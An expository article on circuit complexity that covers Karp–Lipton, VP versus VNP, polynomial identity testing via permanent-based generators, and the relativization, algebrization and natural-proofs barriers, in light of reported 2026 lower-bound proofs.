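Richard Karp and Richard Lipton described in 1982 how NP could have small circuits even if P ≠ NP. For each length ℓ, a very short program might solve every satisfiability problem of that length in ℓ² steps. Their passage appears at the start of the lecture slides *Circuit complexity*.

Karp and Lipton also showed that if NP had polynomial-size circuits, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, where problems have only two alternating quantifiers. In a statement of the form "for every y there is a z that passes a check", small circuits for NP could find z one bit at a time. The statement would then be equivalent to "there is a small circuit that, for every y, outputs a z that passes the check". The circuit does not have to be trusted, because the check rejects any wrong output. This swaps the order of the two quantifiers,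 and repeating the swap removes all further levels. A collapse of the hierarchy is implausible but would not contradict P ≠ NP, so the gap between the uniform and nonuniform statements remains.

For counting, this gap closes if P = NP. Chukhin and colleagues recall a protocol in which a prover sends arithmetic circuits for the permanents of 1×1, 2×2, …, n×n matrices. A randomized checker tests each circuit against the previous one by expanding the permanent along a row. The same idea works for Boolean circuits that compute permanents modulo a large prime. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find and check such circuits without a prover. Polynomial-size circuits for #P functions would then imply polynomial-time algorithms for them.

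Kabanets points out in *Nonuniformly hard Boolean functions and uniform complexity classes* that P ≠ NP could even follow from the existence of small circuits. If every problem solvable in exponential time had polynomial-size circuits, a theorem related to Karp and Lipton's would place exponential time inside the polynomial hierarchy. If P also equalled NP, the hierarchy would equal P, so exponential time would equal polynomial time, contradicting the time hierarchy theorem. P would therefore differ from NP, even though every problem in NP would have small circuits.

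For shallow circuits, uniformity separates a theorem from an open problem. PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, is large enough to cover counting. A computer can evaluate a circuit of polylogarithmic depth using only polylogarithmic memory, provided it can also work out the wiring within that memory. Such circuits therefore cannot solve everything in PSPACE, because a computer can solve more problems with polynomial memory than with polylogarithmic memory. *VPSPACE and a transfer theorem over the complex field* (2007) describes it as open whether shallow circuits can solve everything in PSPACE when a polynomial-time algorithm may produce the wiring. Fortnow's counterpart is stronger, since it concerns #P and circuits that no algorithm has to produce.

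### Shallow and deep circuits

Limiting circuits to depth O((log n)²) does not shrink VP. Mahajan contrasts this with the Boolean classes NC¹, NC², NC³ and so on up to P/poly, where no comparable collapse is known.

Rebalancing takes about log d rounds for a polynomial of degree d. A Boolean circuit of depth n can turn into a polynomial of degree 2ⁿ, so the method may need n rounds and save no depth. The best general conversion, which Michael Paterson and Valiant found in 1976, turns a circuit of size s into one of depth O(s/log s), far above (log s)².

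Evaluating a given Boolean circuit on a given input is a natural candidate for a problem that needs depth. It takes polynomial time, since the gates can be evaluated in order. If NC² circuits could do it, they could do everything in P/poly, and the claims that #P lies outside NC² and outside P/poly would be equivalent. If they cannot, the counterpart, that #P lies outside NC², is true for a reason unrelated to counting. #P includes every yes-or-no problem in P, written as a function with the values 0 and 1, so if any problem in P lies outside NC², #P does too.

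### The parity version

Over the two-element field, the matching statement is that ⊕P, the class of parity questions, does not lie in nonuniform NC². This statement follows if NP is not in P/poly, because randomly filtering solutions reduces NP problems to parity questions. It implies Fortnow's counterpart, because the parity of a count is its last binary digit. The statement remains open, even though the November proofs separate VP from VNP over this field too.

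*Testing Equivalence to the Hamiltonian Cycle Polynomial* (2026) describes this polynomial as complete for VNP over any ring, so it gives a concrete form of the statement. Over the two-element field, its value at a 0/1 matrix is 1 exactly when the matrix's directed graph has an odd number of cycles that visit every vertex exactly once. It is open whether polynomial-size circuits of depth O((log n)²) can determine this parity. The November theorem rules out small circuits only for the polynomial itself, with every coefficient correct.

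Modulo an odd prime p, the permanent of a 0/1 matrix gives only the remainder of a count, which is weaker information than the count itself. According to Chukhin and colleagues, nobody has shown by a deterministic reduction that computing this remainder is NP-hard.

### Encryption

In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) recounts a phone call in which a financial writer confuses VNP with a VPN and asks whether the new proof breaks encryption. It does not, because a lower bound shows that a task is hard and gives an attacker no new algorithm. The proof also doesn't show that encryption is secure, because it concerns algebraic circuits and attackers compute on bits. Aaronson explains that even P ≠ NP would be necessary but not sufficient for security.

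P ≠ NP means that every fast algorithm fails on some instances of an NP-complete problem. Encryption needs problems that are hard for nearly every random key, and whoever makes the key must be able to generate a hard problem together with its solution. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, and P ≠ NP essentially excludes only one of them. In two of the others, encryption based on hard problems is still impossible, either because hard instances are too rare or because nobody can generate them along with their solutions. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) similarly notes that P ≠ NP could be true even if programs work well on the problems people care about. The widely used RSA system depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete, so a fast factoring algorithm could break RSA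 even if P ≠ NP.

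## Polynomial identity testing: what the new bound gives and what it does not

The November theorem gives a faster deterministic algorithm for polynomial identity testing (PIT), the problem of deciding whether an algebraic circuit computes the zero polynomial. A randomized algorithm solves PIT in polynomial time, but nobody has found a deterministic one that does. In 2004 Valentine Kabanets and Russell Impagliazzo showed that a hard polynomial gives a faster deterministic test, and the permanent can now serve as that polynomial. They also showed that a fast deterministic test implies a lower bound for either Boolean or algebraic circuits. The algebraic bound is now a theorem, so this implication no longer tells us anything about Boolean circuits.

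### Random points

The randomized test from Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity, which evaluates a circuit at random numbers, can also compare two circuits, because they compute the same polynomial exactly when their difference is zero. Take the claim that

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac + bd)² + (ad + bc)².

At a = 3, b = 1, c = 4 and d = 2, the left side is 200 and the right side is 296, so the claim is false. The two sides differ by 4abcd, which is 0 whenever one of the variables is 0. If each variable is a random digit from 0 to 9, this happens with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives an upper bound of 40%, which is the degree, 4, divided by the 10 possible values. With random integers from 0 to 399, the bound is 1%, and the probability that three independent trials all give a difference of 0 is at most one in a million. Changing (ac + bd)² to (ac − bd)²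 makes the identity true, and then every trial gives a difference of 0.

The lemma follows from the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots, so a random choice among N values is a root with probability at most d/N. With more variables, let k be the highest power of x₁ in the polynomial and g the coefficient of that power. Since g has degree at most d − k and does not contain x₁, random values make it zero with probability at most (d − k)/N, by the same argument for fewer variables. If g is not zero at those values, the polynomial has degree k in x₁, and a random x₁ is a root with probability at most k/N. The two bounds add up to d/N.

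If the field has too few elements, one can draw the values from a larger field that contains it. Chukhin and colleagues note that, over the integers, computing modulo a random prime keeps the numbers short.

We can test without randomness whether a polynomial is zero by evaluating it at every point of a grid. A nonzero polynomial of degree at most d in each variable is nonzero somewhere on any grid with d + 1 values per variable. But for n variables the grid has (d + 1)ⁿ points, which is exponential in n.

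### Permanents in place of random numbers

Kabanets and Impagliazzo shrank the grid by reducing the number of variables. They adapted a generator that Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson designed for Boolean circuits. They replaced the circuit's n inputs with n permanents, whose entries all come from a smaller set of new variables, the seeds. The test then tries a grid of values for the seeds.

Any two of these permanents may share only a few seeds. For 2×2 permanents, arrange 20 seeds in a table with rows 0 to 3 and columns 0 to 4. For each polynomial h of degree at most 2 with coefficients modulo 5, take the seed in column h(i) of each row i, and fill a 2×2 matrix with these four seeds. There are 5³ = 125 such polynomials, and any two agree in at most two rows. So the 20 seeds give 125 permanents, and any two of them share at most two seeds.

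For m × m permanents, the table has m² rows and q columns, where q is a prime between m² and 2m². Polynomials of degree below k give qᵏ permanents, so we take the smallest k for which qᵏ is at least n. There are at most 2m⁴ seeds.

Suppose that a small circuit computes a nonzero polynomial C(x₁, …, xₙ), but that putting in the permanents gives zero, so that the test fails. The following steps then produce a small circuit for the permanent:

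1. Replace the variables with permanents one at a time. The polynomial is nonzero at the start and zero at the end, so some replacement, say of xᵢ by the permanent pᵢ, makes it zero.
2. Go back to just before that replacement. Give constant values to all later variables and to all seeds outside pᵢ, choosing them so that the polynomial stays nonzero. This leaves a polynomial Q in xᵢ and the m² seeds of pᵢ.
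3. Each permanent already in place now contains at most k − 1 seeds without a value. It has degree one in each of them, so it has at most 2^(k−1) terms, which is less than n. Q therefore has a circuit only polynomially larger than the original one.
4. Q is zero when xᵢ = pᵢ, so xᵢ − pᵢ divides Q, just as x − r divides a polynomial in x with the root r.
5. By a theorem that Erich Kaltofen proved in the 1980s, if a polynomial of low degree has a small circuit, so do its factors. Setting xᵢ to 0 in the factor xᵢ − pᵢ leaves −pᵢ. The m × m permanent therefore has a circuit of size at most nᵇ, for some constant b.

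If m is large enough that the permanent needs more than nᵇ gates, this is impossible, and the test is correct.

### The running time with the 2026 bounds

Anthropic's bound implies that the m × m permanent needs more than nᵇ gates once (log m)^(4/3) exceeds a certain constant times log n. Taking m = 2^O((log n)^(3/4)) is enough, and this is n to a power that tends to zero. The number of seeds is at most 2m⁴, which is also 2^O((log n)^(3/4)).

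If C has degree d, the polynomial after the substitution has degree at most d in each seed variable, so the grid has at most (d + 1)^(2m⁴) points. At each point, the test computes n permanents with Ryser's formula, in about 2ᵐ steps each. If d is polynomial in n, the total time is 2^(n^o(1)), where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. The table compares this with the stronger bound that Zhou credits to OpenAI and with an unproved exponential bound.

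| Lower bound for the m × m permanent | Dimension m that the test needs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2^Ω((log m)^(4/3)), Anthropic | 2^O((log n)^(3/4)) | 2^(2^O((log n)^(3/4))) |
| 2^Ω((log m)²/(log log m)²), OpenAI | 2^O(√(log n)·log log n) | 2^(2^O(√(log n)·log log n)) |
| 2^(m^δ) for a fixed δ > 0, unproved | (log n)^O(1) | 2^((log n)^O(1)) |

Any superpolynomial bound that holds for all large m brings the time below 2^(n^ε) for every fixed ε > 0. The exact form of the November bounds affects only how quickly the exponent falls, and it falls slowly. With every unknown constant set to 1, Anthropic's bound gives about 2^(4·(log n)^(3/4)) seeds, which is fewer than the n original variables only when n is above 2²⁵⁶. The result therefore improves on exponential time asymptotically but has no practical use.

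The calculation needs the lower bound at a specific m for each n. Anthropic's bound holds for all large m, so the test works for all large n. A bound that held only at widely scattered values of m would leave out many input lengths.

The argument also depends on the characteristic of the field. Kaltofen's theorem gives a circuit for the factor in characteristic zero, but in characteristic p it may give only a circuit for the factor raised to a power of p. For example, in characteristic 2, (x + f)² equals x² + f², so a circuit can compute this polynomial from f² without computing f. The argument then needs a further step to recover f. In characteristic 2, it must also use the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial instead of the permanent.

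Over the integers, the degree condition must also cover constants, because repeated squaring can produce enormous numbers. Chukhin and colleagues recall that deciding whether a circuit without variables computes zero is as hard as PIT for all integer circuits. The calculation therefore applies to circuits of polynomial formal degree, in which the numbers stay short.

Even an exponential lower bound for the permanent would give only a quasipolynomial test this way. Other constructions can do better. The generator's points depend only on the circuit's size and degree, and such a list of points is called a hitting set. According to Chukhin and colleagues, hitting sets only slightly better than trivial for circuits with few variables would yield hitting sets of nearly polynomial size for general circuits. The permanent generator does not supply these few-variable hitting sets, because its pool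 of seeds is larger than any small fixed number of variables.

### From a fast test to a lower bound

The implication in the other direction starts from a fast deterministic test. Kabanets and Impagliazzo argued by contradiction, assuming that such a test exists, that NEXP has polynomial-size Boolean circuits, and that the permanent has polynomial-size algebraic circuits over the integers.

In 2002 Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Wigderson proved that if NEXP lies in P/poly, then NEXP equals MA, the class of problems whose proofs a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can check. MA lies in the polynomial hierarchy, so if NEXP lies in P/poly, Toda's theorem implies that a polynomial-time algorithm that can look up permanents of 0/1 matrices could solve every problem in NEXP.

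To compute those permanents, a nondeterministic algorithm can guess the circuits p₁, …, pₙ that a prover would send in the protocol for permanents of growing size, and check each against the one before. For a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it checks that

p₂(a, b, c, d) − a·p₁(d) − b·p₁(c)

is the zero polynomial. If p₁ is correct and every such identity holds, all the circuits are correct. Each check is an instance of PIT, so the fast test replaces the randomness that a checker would otherwise need. Every problem in NEXP would then have a nondeterministic algorithm running in less than exponential time, which contradicts the hierarchy theorem for nondeterministic time.

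Chukhin and colleagues give a refined form that also allows nondeterministic algorithms for PIT. If such algorithms solve PIT over the integers in time 2^(N^ε) for every ε > 0, where N is the input length, then the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits over the integers or P/poly does not contain all of NEXP ∩ coNEXP. This class consists of the problems for which both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs checkable in exponential time.

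The 2004 implication is that if there is a fast identity test, then NEXP is not in P/poly or the permanent is hard. The November theorem proves the second alternative, that the permanent is hard, because a circuit over the integers is also a circuit over the rational numbers. The table shows when the implication is true.

| Fast test exists | NEXP is not in P/poly | Implication if the permanent is easy | Implication if the permanent is hard |
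|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | true |
| yes | no | **false** | true |
| no | yes | true | true |
| no | no | true | true |

Before November, the implication ruled out having a fast test, small circuits for NEXP and an easy permanent all at once. The November theorem rules this out by itself, because it shows that the permanent is hard. Given a hard permanent, the implication is true whether or not a fast test exists and whether or not NEXP has small circuits, so if we found a fast test, we could no longer use the implication to conclude anything about NEXP.

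Combining the two directions does not help either. A hard permanent gives a subexponential test for circuits of polynomial formal degree. From such a test, the 2004 argument would show only that either NEXP is hard for Boolean circuits or the permanent is hard for algebraic circuits. Since the permanent's hardness was the starting point, this does not establish that NEXP is hard.

### Either a Boolean bound or an algebraic one

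Kabanets and Impagliazzo also had a version without any premise about PIT, but its Boolean alternative concerned a larger class than NEXP, in which the exponential-time check can call on randomized algorithms. Chukhin and colleagues obtained a version for a class with ordinary deterministic checks. They proved that at least one of the following is true:

- Some problem in NE has no Boolean circuits of size 2ⁿ/(2n) for infinitely many input lengths n.
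- VP⁰ ≠ VNP⁰ over the integers.

NE is the part of NEXP in which checking a proof takes time 2^O(n). The lower bound on circuit size is close to the largest possible, since every function of n bits has a circuit with about 2ⁿ/n gates. For n = 20, the bound is 26,214 gates and the maximum is roughly twice that. The Boolean alternative would also imply that, for every fixed k, some problem in NP has no circuits of size nᵏ. This is weaker than placing NP outside P/poly, because the hard problem may depend on k.

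The paper described both alternatives as "far beyond current techniques". The algebraic one now holds, so the theorem gives no information about NE.

The proof shows why no Boolean result remains, because it derives the bound for NE from the assumption that VP⁰ = VNP⁰. It does so by reducing satisfiability to PIT. The reduction divides the n input bits of a Boolean circuit into d blocks and introduces one variable for each possible setting of each block. Each satisfying input gives a term, the product of the d variables that match it, and the polynomial is the sum of these terms. With two blocks of one bit each and variables u₀, u₁, v₀ and v₁, exclusive OR becomes u₀v₁ + u₁v₀. The polynomial is zero exactly when no input satisfies the circuit. It has degree d and at most about d·2^(n/d) variables.

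Under the assumption, these polynomials have small algebraic circuits. A nondeterministic algorithm guesses the circuits and checks them through identities of degree d. Over the integers, a polynomial is zero exactly when the sum of its squared coefficients is zero. Each guessed circuit decomposes into products of two factors, each involving at most two thirds of the blocks, so the algorithm can compute this sum in about 2^(5n/6) steps instead of 2ⁿ. This gives an algorithm for unsatisfiability that is faster than exhaustive search, and Ryan Williams's method turns such algorithms into circuit lower bounds. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, found the theorem and this zero test in an automated research session.

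Without the assumption, there may be no small circuits to guess. Circuits of quasipolynomial size would not be enough, because for t = 2^(n/d) variables, a circuit of size 2^((log t)²) has 2^((n/d)²) gates, which is more than 2ⁿ when n > d².

The new tests remain useful as algorithms. One handles circuits of size s that compute polynomials of constant degree d in t variables over a fixed finite field. It takes time of order s·t^(d−1), compared with s·t^d for computing all coefficients. It evaluates the circuit and all its first partial derivatives at points with at most d − 1 nonzero coordinates. For example, the product x₁x₂x₃ is zero at every point with only two nonzero coordinates, but its derivative x₂x₃ is nonzero at some of these points.

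Chukhin and colleagues proved that saving a further factor of t^ε, even with a nondeterministic algorithm, would imply either the same bound for NE or a lower bound for one explicit family of polynomials. The algebraic bound is N^(1+δ) gates for polynomials in N variables, for infinitely many N and every δ < ε. The November theorem makes this alternative true as well. A polynomial in the family can encode a logical formula, and it then becomes the sum, over all satisfying assignments, of the product of the variables that stand for 1s. If the satisfying assignments are exactly the n × n permutation matrices, the sum is the permanent once the variables for the formula's helper bits are set to 1, so small circuits for the family would give small circuits for the permanent. In characteristic 2, the same argument works with the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial. Chukhin and colleagues' theorem would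 therefore not turn a faster test into a Boolean lower bound.

### Versions with a purely Boolean conclusion

In 1982 Ravi Kannan proved unconditionally that, for every fixed k, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains problems without circuits of size nᵏ. If the permanent had small algebraic circuits, MA would contain that level, and the same bound would hold for MA. So either the permanent is hard or, for every fixed k, MA contains problems without circuits of size nᵏ. The November theorem again proves only that the permanent is hard, which does not settle whether the bound holds for MA.

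Chukhin and colleagues recount that Rahul Santhanam removed the algebraic alternative in 2009 by allowing MA one extra bit that depends only on the input length. His proof splits into cases by the size of Boolean circuits for a problem in PSPACE, so it gives a Boolean bound in every case. Nobody has proved the result without the extra bit. Also, a bound for each fixed power nᵏ does not place MA outside P/poly.

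A stronger kind of derandomization would give a purely Boolean result, that NEXP is not in P/poly. Suppose a nondeterministic algorithm could estimate, in subexponential time, what fraction of inputs a given Boolean circuit accepts. It could then replace the random checks in MA, so every problem in MA would have a subexponential-time nondeterministic algorithm. If NEXP were in P/poly, it would equal MA, and its problems would have such algorithms too, which contradicts the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem. This argument, also from the 2002 work of Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Wigderson, does not involve the permanent.

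The generator built from permanents guarantees that a nonzero polynomial of low degree stays nonzero, and the proof depends on factoring polynomials. It does not provide estimates of how often a Boolean circuit accepts. Those estimates require bits that Boolean circuits cannot distinguish from random ones, and the usual way to produce such bits starts from a function that is hard for Boolean circuits.

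Chukhin and colleagues also proved a quantitative result that remains useful after the November theorem. It concerns formulas with n variables and at most a constant times n clauses, each containing at most three variables or negated variables. If the N × N permanent has integer circuits of size s(N), then a randomized checker can verify in time s(Dn)·nᴰ, for some constant D, that such a formula is unsatisfiable, with the help of a single message that works for all formulas of the same length. The permanent may still have quasipolynomial circuits, and if it does, these checks take quasipolynomial time. Proving that no checks are that fast would therefore rule out such circuits, which is a stronger lower bound for the permanent.

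The same theorem holds if Boolean circuits for a particular problem in ⊕P replace the circuits for the permanent. If no polynomial-time checker of this kind exists, that problem has no polynomial-size Boolean circuits, so ⊕P is not contained in P/poly. But proving that no such checker exists would already prove P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could decide unsatisfiability without any message.

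## Do the known barriers to proving P ≠ NP apply to the new method?

Three theorems, which complexity theorists call barriers, show that large families of proof methods cannot settle P versus NP. All three concern Boolean computation, so none of them applied to proofs of VP ≠ VNP. But a Boolean version of the November proofs would have to use methods that none of the three rules out.

### Relativization

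An oracle for a set A of strings answers in one step whether a given string belongs to A. P^A and NP^A are P and NP with every algorithm allowed to consult this oracle. A proof relativizes if it still works when every algorithm in it gets the same oracle. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed a set A with P^A = NP^A and a set B with P^B ≠ NP^B. A relativizing proof of P ≠ NP would also prove the false statement P^A ≠ NP^A, so no such proof exists. B rules out a relativizing proof of P = NP in the same way.

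Any PSPACE-complete problem can serve as A. With this oracle, a polynomial-time algorithm can solve everything in PSPACE. An NP algorithm with the same oracle can't solve anything more, because a computer with polynomial memory can try all candidate proofs in turn and compute the oracle's answers.

Diagonalization produces B. The problem that separates P^B from NP^B is to decide, given n ones as input, whether B contains a string of n bits. Such a string is a proof that the answer is "yes", so the problem is in NP^B. The construction takes the polynomial-time algorithms one at a time and picks a new large n for each, far enough from the others to avoid interference. It runs the algorithm on n ones and answers "no" to every query about a string of n bits. It then makes the algorithm's output wrong: if the output is "yes", B gets no strings of that length, and if it is "no", B gets one that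 the algorithm never queried. For n = 20, an algorithm with n² steps can query at most 400 of the roughly one million strings, so an unqueried one is always available.

Diagonalization usually relativizes because it runs the algorithms on its list without examining how they work. Five months before the November proofs, Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that nobody knows how to handle general polynomial-time algorithms except by simulating them, and that relativization means simulation and diagonalization will not settle P versus NP. A proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every polynomial-time algorithm for the clique problem, including any that don't search for cliques but instead, for example, compare two eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph.

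### Algebrization

Around 1990, complexity theorists found proofs that do not relativize. These proofs convert a Boolean formula into a polynomial and evaluate it at numbers other than 0 and 1. This step, called arithmetization, fails for an oracle because an oracle has no formula to convert.

In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended the barrier to cover arithmetization by also allowing access to the oracle as a polynomial. Let Ã be a low-degree extension of the oracle A, meaning a family of low-degree polynomials over finite fields that agree with A on all bit strings. A proof that a class C is not contained in a class D algebrizes if it also shows, for every A and every such Ã, that C^Ã is not contained in D^A.

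No proof of P ≠ NP can algebrize. Let A again be PSPACE-complete, and let Ã be its multilinear extension. A computer with polynomial memory can evaluate Ã by adding its 2ⁿ terms one at a time, so NP^Ã lies in PSPACE, which lies in P^A. Aaronson and Wigderson used other oracles to show that no proof of P = NP can algebrize either.

### Natural proofs

The barrier that Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich published in 1997 concerns circuit lower bounds. Many such proofs find a property that a hard function has and that no function with small circuits has. The property is natural against P/poly if it is

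- constructive: an algorithm can recognize it from the table of a function's 2ⁿ values, in time polynomial in 2ⁿ;
- large: at least a 2^−O(n) fraction of all functions of n bits have it;
- useful: for large n, no function with polynomial-size circuits has it.

A natural property against P/poly would break strong pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function has a secret key of k bits and a circuit of size polynomial in k. Suppose that, for some fixed ε > 0, no attack running in time 2^(k^ε) can distinguish it from a truly random function. If its inputs are restricted to n = k^(ε/2) bits, its circuits still have size polynomial in n, so it never has the property, while a random function has it with probability at least 2^−O(n). An attacker could then distinguish the two by computing the whole truth table and checking the property, which takes time 2^O(n), less than 2^(k^ε). So if pseudorandom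 functions of this strength exist, as most cryptographers believe, no natural property against P/poly exists.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not remove this barrier, which needs security only up to 2^(k^ε) for some ε > 0, however small. According to Zhou, the new algorithms for satisfiability with n variables take time 2^O(n·log log n/√(log n)), which is not 2^O(n^(1−δ)) for any fixed δ > 0.

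Matrix rank shows how a property can be constructive and large without being useful. The values of a function on 2n input bits can be arranged in a 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ matrix, with the first half of the input choosing the row and the second half the column. Invertibility over the two-element field is constructive because Gaussian elimination can check it, and large because about 29% of large random matrices have it. It isn't useful because the function that tests whether the two halves are equal has an invertible matrix, the identity, but needs a circuit of only 2n − 1 gates.

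A diagonal argument constructs a single function and need not identify any property that random functions share, so it can avoid the largeness condition. For this reason, Aaronson thinks diagonalization should let the proofs of 23 November evade the natural-proofs barrier. The proofs also contain a rank argument, but this does not undermine his view. A month before the proofs, Garlík, Gryaznov and colleagues (2026) observed in *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* that the barrier allows a natural argument to prove a statement A and a different kind of argument to then derive a strong lower bound from A.

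### Natural proofs for polynomials

Two groups independently developed an algebraic version of natural proofs in 2017 and 2018. It replaces the table of values with the list of a polynomial's coefficients. An equation for a class of polynomials is a nonzero polynomial in the coefficients that is zero for every member of the class. For example, ax² + bxy + cy² is the square of a linear expression only if b² − 4ac = 0. For xy, b² − 4ac is 1, so xy is not such a square. A lower bound is algebraically natural if it comes from an equation that has circuits of size polynomial in the number of coefficients. Largeness then follows automatically, because a nonzero polynomial is nonzero at most points.

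Many of the established algebraic lower bounds are natural in this sense. Garlík and colleagues describe it as open whether any compelling assumption rules out such proofs for general algebraic circuits. The cryptographic evidence does not simply carry over, because low-degree polynomials are easy to tell from random functions. Every polynomial in one variable of degree at most 2 satisfies

f(0) − 3f(1) + 3f(2) − f(3) = 0,

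so three of these values determine the fourth.

The partial results are mixed. Ramya, Saptharishi and Tengse report that efficient equations exist for the polynomials in VP with bounded coefficients and, over finite fields, for all of VP. But efficient equations also exist for the corresponding parts of VNP. An equation that vanishes on all of VNP also vanishes on the permanent, so it cannot separate the two classes.

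In the other direction, if the permanent is exponentially hard, VNP has no efficient equations over fields of characteristic zero. The proof uses a construction similar to the generator used in identity testing. It takes a long list of permanents, any two of which share few seeds, and uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial. Because the permanent is assumed to be exponentially hard, permanents of polynomial dimension are enough to make any efficient equation nonzero for some choice of seeds, and the resulting polynomial is still in VNP.

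The November bounds are too weak for this argument. A polynomial of degree n in n variables can have nearly 4ⁿ coefficients, and Anthropic's bound would require permanents of dimension 2^O(n^(3/4)), which are too large for VNP. Even with stronger bounds, the argument would limit proofs that a polynomial family lies outside VNP, but it would not directly limit proofs that the permanent lies outside VP.

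It is unclear whether the November bounds are algebraically natural. Garlík and colleagues note that natural proofs always give border bounds, because an equation that vanishes on a class also vanishes on limits of its members. A method that works only for exact computation is therefore not natural. OpenAI's and Zhou's bounds also hold for border circuits, so this test does not rule out that they are natural. If they are, that would not contradict any well-supported assumption.

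### What rank can achieve alone

In a rank method, as Garlík and colleagues define it, a linear map turns each polynomial into a matrix. The proof shows that polynomials with small circuits give matrices of low rank and that the target polynomial gives one of high rank. Klim Efremenko, Ankit Garg, Rafael Oliveira and Wigderson proved unconditional limits on this method in 2018. For tensors with three blocks of n variables, it cannot prove a rank above 8n, although most such tensors have rank about n²/3. These limits, and later extensions to some methods that use higher-order tensors, apply to tensor rank and to sums of powers of linear expressions, but not to circuit size.

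For circuits, there is a more direct obstacle. The polynomial

(1 + x₁x₄)(1 + x₂x₃) + w(1 + x₁x₂)(1 + x₃x₄)

has a 4 × 4 coefficient matrix for each of the three ways to divide its variables into two pairs. For all but at most 12 values of the constant w, all three matrices have the full rank of 4. Ran Raz and Amir Yehudayoff extended this pattern to 2n variables. Their polynomial has circuits with about n³ gates and, over large enough fields, the full rank of 2ⁿ for every equal division. High rank across every division is therefore no proof that a polynomial is hard. Rank alone has worked against restricted circuits, such as those of constant depth.

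Some of the price lists of 24 November contain information that no single matrix rank can supply, so they can prove lower bounds on tensor rank that rank methods cannot. The tensor for multiplying two N × N matrices has three blocks of N² variables, so a rank method cannot prove that its rank exceeds 8N². Zhou credits OpenAI with proving that the matrix multiplication exponent is exactly 9/4. This implies that the tensor's rank is at least N^(9/4), which is greater than 8N² when N exceeds 4,096.

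They may also have made the diagonalization unnecessary. Zhou states that OpenAI's geometric theorem provides a hypothesis, called Flat, that Anthropic's proof uses. It seems likely that Flat defines the case that the rank argument closes. If so, the other case never occurs. Zhou does not draw this conclusion, but his proof derives a lower bound for explicit polynomials from the price lists without diagonalizing against circuits. Aaronson's explanation would then fit the proofs of 23 November but not the later ones.

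### An oracle for algebraic circuits

Aaronson expects that there is also a way to explain how the proofs evade an algebraic form of relativization, but says he doesn't yet know how to explain it. The first commenter on his post asked whether such a barrier exists at all. One natural way to define it is to give arithmetic circuits an extra gate that computes some chosen polynomial h in a single step. A proof would relativize if it worked for every family of such gates.

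The decomposition of circuits suggests how the November proofs avoid the barrier. A small circuit breaks into a limited number of low-rank terms because every gate adds or multiplies. A gate for h could output a polynomial of high rank across every division, which the decomposition could not break up. The rank step therefore depends on what the gates are, even if the diagonalization does not. A Boolean argument that depended on its gates in this way might also avoid the relativization and algebrization barriers.

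### Case splits in Boolean complexity

Some proofs in Boolean complexity already split into cases and diagonalize. One is Kannan's 1982 proof that the second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains problems without circuits of size nᵏ. There are only 2^O(nᵏ·log n) circuits of size nᵏ, but 2^(n^(k+1)) ways to assign answers to the first n^(k+1) inputs, so for large n some pattern of answers matches no such circuit. A formula with a fixed number of quantifiers can define the first such pattern in alphabetical order, by stating that every circuit of size nᵏ disagrees with it somewhere and that every earlier pattern matches one of these circuits. The problem whose answers follow this pattern is therefore in the hierarchy.

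The last step is to show that the second level of the hierarchy contains a hard problem. If some NP problem has no polynomial-size circuits, that problem is already in the second level, which contains NP. If every NP problem has polynomial-size circuits, then by the Karp-Lipton theorem the hierarchy collapses to its second level, which therefore contains the diagonal problem. Nobody knows which of the two cases holds.

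Harry Buhrman, Fortnow and Thomas Thierauf proved in 1998 that MA-EXP is not contained in P/poly. MA-EXP is the version of MA in which the proof may be exponentially long and the randomized check may take exponential time. Suppose that MA-EXP had polynomial-size circuits. The argument then runs as follows:

1. PSPACE would have them too, because MA-EXP contains it.
2. Every PSPACE problem has a protocol in which an untrusted prover answers a randomized checker's questions. Working out the answers takes only polynomial memory, so a small circuit could give them, and the prover could send that circuit as a single message. PSPACE would therefore equal MA.
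3. The same equality for exponentially longer inputs would make MA-EXP equal to EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory.
4. With exponential memory, a computer can search through all tables of 2ⁿ values for the first one that no circuit of size 2^(n/2) computes. EXPSPACE therefore contains a problem outside P/poly, which contradicts the assumption.

The protocol relies on arithmetization, so this proof does not relativize, and the final diagonalization keeps it from being natural. But Aaronson and Wigderson showed that it algebrizes, and that no algebrizing proof can place NEXP outside P/poly. This combination of methods can therefore prove lower bounds for classes just above NEXP but not for NEXP itself, which is far above NP.

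The classes have to be large because the diagonal step searches through circuits. A problem outside P/poly must be too hard for circuits of every polynomial size, but a check that runs in time nᶜ does not have time to read a circuit of size n^(c+1). Exponential time removes this difficulty. Kannan's theorem avoids it by fixing the circuit size bound nᵏ in advance, so it gives a different hard problem for each k. To reach NP, a proof would have to greatly reduce the complexity of the diagonal problem. The compression in the November proofs seems to do this for VNP.

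### Compression for algorithms with little memory

A Boolean form of compression exists for algorithms that use very little memory. In 1999 Richard Lipton and Anastasios Viglas used it to show that no algorithm solves satisfiability in time nᶜ with memory n^o(1) if c is less than √2. Such an algorithm would turn a nondeterministic computation of time t into a deterministic one that uses little memory and takes time tᶜ, up to small factors.

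We divide that computation into t^(c/2) stretches of equal length. It succeeds exactly when there are intermediate states such that, for every stretch, the computation leads from one state to the next. Guessing the states and checking one stretch takes only about t^(c/2) time, but requires two alternating quantifiers. Applying the assumed algorithm to the inner "for every" removes that quantifier and raises the time to the power c, which gives t^(c²/2). If c < √2, this is less than t. All nondeterministic computations could then be sped up, which contradicts the time hierarchy theorem.

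Ryan Williams later raised the exponent from √2 to about 1.8, and he and Samuel Buss proved that arguments of this pattern cannot raise it further. The method also depends on the limit on memory, because without it a state can be as long as the whole running time, and writing down many intermediate states then saves no time.

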